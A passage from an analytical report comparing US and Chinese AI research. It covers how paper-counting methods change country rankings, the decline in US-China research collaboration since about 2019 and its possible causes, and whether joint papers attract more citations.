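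The gap between those ratios is in the direction we would expect if fractional counting reduced the US total more than China's. However, it doesn't measure that effect, because although both sources use OpenAlex, the Index counts only computer science and Hung relies on OECD.AI's selection of topics. Hung also compares citations per paper, but those results are unusable because the text states both that the United States had the highest figure throughout the period and that China overtook it around 2018 or 2019.

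Disagreements about which country leads are more common in individual branches of AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that ranks countries in critical technologies, compared papers in the top 10 percent by citations. It found that China produced more of these papers than the United States in machine learning from 2018 to 2022, and that the two were about level in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. CSET tried to reproduce this with its own data, also using the top 10 percent, and found the United States ahead in both branches.

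It would be easy to blame the counting rule, because ASPI divides credit by author and CSET uses full counting. Fractional counting probably did help China in ASPI's ranking. But CSET lists three other differences:

- ASPI took its papers from Web of Science, while CSET used its merged database of six sources.
- ASPI searched titles and abstracts for keywords, while CSET used software that assigns papers to fields of study.
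- ASPI ranked citations among the papers its searches had found, while CSET ranked them within subject fields, so the two used different citation thresholds even though both called them the top 10 percent.

Any of these could have changed which country led. CSET's results show how much the choice of topic matters. Using the same database and counting rule, CSET found that China was ahead in highly cited AI research as a whole during those years. To measure the effect of the counting rule, someone would have to apply ASPI's fractional counting to CSET's papers and change nothing else.

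Country totals for NeurIPS 2025 are also hard to compare because they don't all count papers. *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics website Paper Copilot, lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. It covers 5,275 accepted papers, close to the 5,290 that NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports for the main track. The two countries' figures add up to about four times the number of papers, so they must count authors, and probably count people who wrote several papers more than once.

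Counting authors gives more weight to papers with large teams. A Chinese paper with twelve authors counts as much as three American papers with four authors each, whereas fractional counting would give China one credit and the United States three. China's 33 percent lead in authors could therefore be larger or smaller than its lead in papers, depending on which country has bigger teams. Paper Copilot also seems to count Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong is missing from its list of the eight leading countries, although the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 entries, nearly as many as eighth-place Australia's 455.

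*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) also reports that China has become the conference's largest contributor. The chart in its companion article, *From Beijing to San Francisco*, uses another unit, counting each institution named on a paper once. A paper by three Beijing universities would add three entries for China, while a paper by a single American laboratory would add one for the United States.

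WIRED reported 141 joint papers at the conference. Giving one country all the credit for them, instead of counting each paper once for both countries, would change the gap between the US and Chinese totals by at most 141 papers. A smaller lead under full counting could disappear under lead-author counting because of joint papers alone. A larger lead could be reversed only if the leading country also lost more credit than the other country to coauthors in the rest of the world.

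## What falling collaboration since 2019 does to the comparison

If American and Chinese researchers write fewer highly cited papers together, both countries' totals can fall even if nothing else about their research has changed. Comparisons between years therefore need to account for changes in joint work. Several studies have found a decline in joint work since about 2019, but most cover all of science or a wide range of technologies, and the evidence for AI alone is weaker.

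### Joint AI papers since 2019

The first reports of a decline in US-China AI collaboration came from the 2022 AI Index, which counted 9,660 joint papers for 2021. *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (Feng, 2022) compared this with more than 10,000 the year before. Tech Monitor called it the first fall since at least 2010 and blamed the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage. An article on Stanford HAI's website put the peak in 2019 rather than 2020. In it, Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the Index's steering committee, said the dip might only reflect a lag in the data.

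The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), supported Perrault's caution by raising the count for 2021 to 10,470, 2.1 percent more than in 2020. Databases sometimes take until the middle of the year to collect the previous year's papers, so the count for the latest year in a series tends to be too low. The new edition also added Chinese-language papers, but few of those are likely to be US-China collaborations.

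CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found a similar rise of about 3 percent. Stanford HAI also used CSET's data, so the two findings aren't independent. ETO contrasted the rise with a Japanese government analysis in which US-China papers in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021. Joint AI papers were still increasing that year, but more slowly than at any time since 2010, while the world's AI journal articles increased by 14.8 percent.

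WIRED counted 134 joint papers among 4,497 at NeurIPS in 2024 (3.0 percent) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7 percent). The number of joint papers rose by 5 percent, but the total number of papers grew by 18 percent, so the joint share fell. Keeping the 2024 share would have required about 158 joint papers in 2025, and a shortfall of 17 could easily be chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period, using 1.4 million publications in Web of Science. They place the peak of international AI collaboration in 2017–2021 and call 2022–2025 a time of "strategic bifurcation". These phases describe the network of all collaborating countries, which could split into two groups even if the number of US-China papers stayed fairly steady.

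### Collaboration relative to output

The clearest evidence that collaboration peaked in 2019 comes from ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which covers much more than AI, with over 7 million papers on 74 technologies. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved researchers in the United States, but the share has since fallen to just over a quarter. The falling share alone doesn't show that US-China work declined, because it would have fallen about as far if that work had held steady while China's collaborations with other countries grew to about 2.6 times their 2016 level.

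ASPI also measured the amount of US-China work directly. It gave each joint paper a weight that depends on how many of the authors are in the two countries. A paper by one American and one Chinese researcher has a larger weight than a paper by the same two people and three Germans. The total of these weights, *C*, peaked in 2019. ASPI then divided it by the geometric average of the two countries' research outputs, *R*, to get what it calls collaboration intensity:

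$$I_{US,China} = \frac{C_{US,China}}{\sqrt{R_{US} \times R_{China}}}$$

Suppose each country produces 1,000 papers and their weighted collaboration is 50. The intensity is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. If China's output then grows to 4,000 while US output and collaboration stay the same, the denominator doubles to 2,000 and the intensity halves to 0.025. By this measure, US-China collaboration is returning to its 2005 level. Because of the weights, *C* can also fall without any drop in the number of joint papers if more of them include authors from other countries.

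US-China collaboration in AI was falling behind the growth of the two countries' research long before 2019. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) analysed almost 2 million AI papers from OpenAlex in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. For each year, they compared the number of US-China papers with the number in a random model that gave every country about as many partners and collaborations as it had. The actual number grew from 2000 to 2021 but fell further below the model's prediction. They scored the gap by how unusual it would be under the model, so the score can't be converted into a number of missing papers.

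Much of the decline in China's rate of foreign collaboration comes from the growth of its domestic research. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that China's output in all fields rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while papers without foreign coauthors rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. That means papers with foreign coauthors also increased, from about 140,000 to 230,000, even as their share fell from 23 to 18 percent. Computer science was among the fields where the share fell least.

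Wagner's conclusion that a falling share shouldn't be mistaken for withdrawal is right for China's foreign collaboration as a whole, but work with Americans shows a different pattern. In *Scientific Isolation* (2025), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues weighted Chinese papers by the proportion of foreign authors. The American share fell from 3.5 percent of Chinese publications in 2017 to 2.4 percent in 2021, while the European share stayed at 2.4 percent. Growth in domestic papers would have lowered both shares, so it can't explain why only the American one fell.

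Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, also found that joint papers rose for decades as a share of the two countries' combined output and then began to fall. All these results are for science as a whole, so they make a decline in AI collaboration plausible but can't show how large it was.

### Possible causes

US-China collaboration began to fall around the time of the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to early 2022. Many of its cases concerned undisclosed Chinese posts or income rather than espionage. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of researchers at leading US universities. Among scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the Initiative. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that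 most scientists of Chinese origin in the United States feared investigation, and that this fear discouraged experienced researchers from seeking federal money, especially in engineering and computer science.

Chinese policy may have contributed too. In 2020 China's science ministry began encouraging researchers to publish in domestic journals. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that China's last two five-year plans, unlike the plan for 2016–20, had no separate section on international scientific cooperation. But it cautions against concluding that cooperation no longer matters to Beijing. The pandemic also interrupted travel.

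A dispute over sanctions may affect the next count of joint papers. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS issued a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions law, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The policy would have excluded papers by researchers at any organisation under US sanctions, such as Huawei, including papers with American coauthors. Two days later the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit. NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March and apologised for what it called an error, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Some Chinese researchers may still have stayed away, so a drop in joint papers at the 2026 conference wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer Americans and Chinese were collaborating.

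### Whether collaboration makes papers better

Joint work matters for comparisons of quality because, in CSET's data for all fields, 33 percent of China's papers with foreign coauthors were in the top 10 percent by citations, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. If collaboration doesn't cause this gap, researchers who lose their foreign partners may keep writing highly cited papers.

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed study of US-China AI papers in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, an earlier version of the *Scientific Reports* article. They assigned each of 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. They then matched joint papers with papers that had the same year, team size and last-author institution but no coauthor in the other country,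 and compared citations over the first two years.

Chinese-led papers with American coauthors attracted more citations than the matched papers throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese coauthors had no citation advantage in the first decade but a clear one in the last five years. AlShebli and colleagues found the same general pattern when they compared papers with the same last author, counted citations over five years, or excluded citations from the lead author's own country. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science.

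AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers were more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. This suggests that having two national audiences doesn't fully explain the success of joint papers. The finding is also better evidence than a comparison of WIRED's NeurIPS count with CSET's worldwide figures, because AlShebli and colleagues took all the papers from one database.

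Still, matching can't remove every difference between the papers. Comparing papers by the same last author rules out that joint papers just come from better laboratory heads, but a professor may invite foreign partners to join the most promising projects. The partners may also be unusually good. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China were far more likely than others in China to work with Americans. They were also more productive and more cited, so some of the advantage of joint papers probably comes from who writes them.

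The China Initiative offers a better test because it disrupted collaborations for political reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American coauthors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. Before 2018, the two groups had similar publication records. Afterwards, those with American coauthors lost about 6 percent of their citations and 9 percent of their papers in top journals, relative to the other group. The researchers who lost American coauthors found enough new ones elsewhere to replace them, but the replacements had weaker citation records.

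The losses were largest for researchers whose American partners had usually been last authors, while those whose partners had mostly been middle authors saw little change. We would expect this if the senior partners had made an important contribution. However, Aghion and colleagues left computer science out of this part of the analysis because author order is less informative there.

They also roughly estimated that losing US collaborations reduced China's output of papers in top journals by about 20 percent. That estimate is much less reliable, because the measured loss among the researchers they studied was only about 1 percent of China's top-journal papers, and the rest comes from assuming that other Chinese researchers were affected in proportion. The study covers most of the natural sciences and medicine, so the effect in AI could be larger or smaller.

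The fall in collaboration seems to have hurt American researchers too. Jia, Roberts and colleagues, in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, found that American life scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere, especially when the quality of their papers was taken into account. Lost partners may not be the only reason. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, found that scientists with Chinese coauthors received 17.5 percent less federal funding per year than similar scientists with other foreign coauthors. Those with Chinese coauthors also changed topics more often, which tends to reduce citations.

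Taken together, these studies make it likely that collaboration improves papers, but by much less than the gap between 33 and 10 percent.

### Effects on rates and totals

A decline in joint work can lower a country's highly cited rate even if every type of paper does as well as before. Let *s* be the share of China's papers that have foreign coauthors. At CSET's rates, the percentage of all Chinese papers that are highly cited is:

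$$33s + 10(1 - s) = 10 + 23s$$

If the share of China's papers with US coauthors falls from 25 to 15 percent, China's highly cited rate falls from 15.75 to 13.45 percent. But if China's total output doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 papers at the same time, its number of highly cited papers still rises from 15,750 to 26,900.

This example assumes that collaboration accounts for the whole difference between the two groups. At the other extreme, the researchers who stop collaborating could do equally good work without foreign coauthors. China's overall rate would then stay at 15.75 percent, but the rate for domestic papers would rise from 10 to 12.7 percent because they would now include these researchers' stronger work. An analyst who looked only at domestic papers might conclude that Chinese research had improved, even though the same people were doing equally good work with different coauthors.

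Totals depend on what the former partners publish next. In the earlier example from CSET's 2021 data, the United States had 357 highly cited AI papers and China 588, including 100 joint papers in both totals. Suppose 50 of the joint papers are no longer written together:

| What replaces the 50 joint papers | United States | China | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 307 | 538 | 231 |
| Equally cited papers by each side | 357 | 588 | 231 |
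| Equally cited papers by the Chinese authors only | 307 | 588 | 281 |
| Equally cited papers by the American authors only | 357 | 538 | 181 |

If nothing replaces the lost joint papers, the United States loses 14 percent of its total and China 8.5 percent, but the gap between them stays the same because both lose the same number of papers. The gap changes only if researchers in one country replace more of those papers than researchers in the other. Before 2018, about three-quarters of US-China papers in all fields had more than one Chinese author, while about half had more than one American, according to Aghion and colleagues. The Chinese authors may therefore have been more likely to have a team that could continue, though many had depended on a senior American partner.

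China stays ahead in every row, but the same effect could reverse a lead as small as the one the US has among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

Joint papers with Americans can't explain how China overtook the United States in highly cited AI research, because under full counting they add equally to both totals. CSET found that much of China's gain came from papers with no foreign coauthors, so more work with Europe or the rest of Asia can't explain all of it either. CSET puts China ahead from 2016, before US-China joint work is thought to have peaked.

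Chinese papers without foreign coauthors have also become more cited across science as a whole. Wagner reports that their average citations, relative to the world average for the same field and year, rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 in 2025, though the latest figures are provisional. Some of this rise could come from researchers who used to have foreign coauthors and now publish without them, but they probably don't account for most of it, because the number of Chinese papers with foreign coauthors was also growing.
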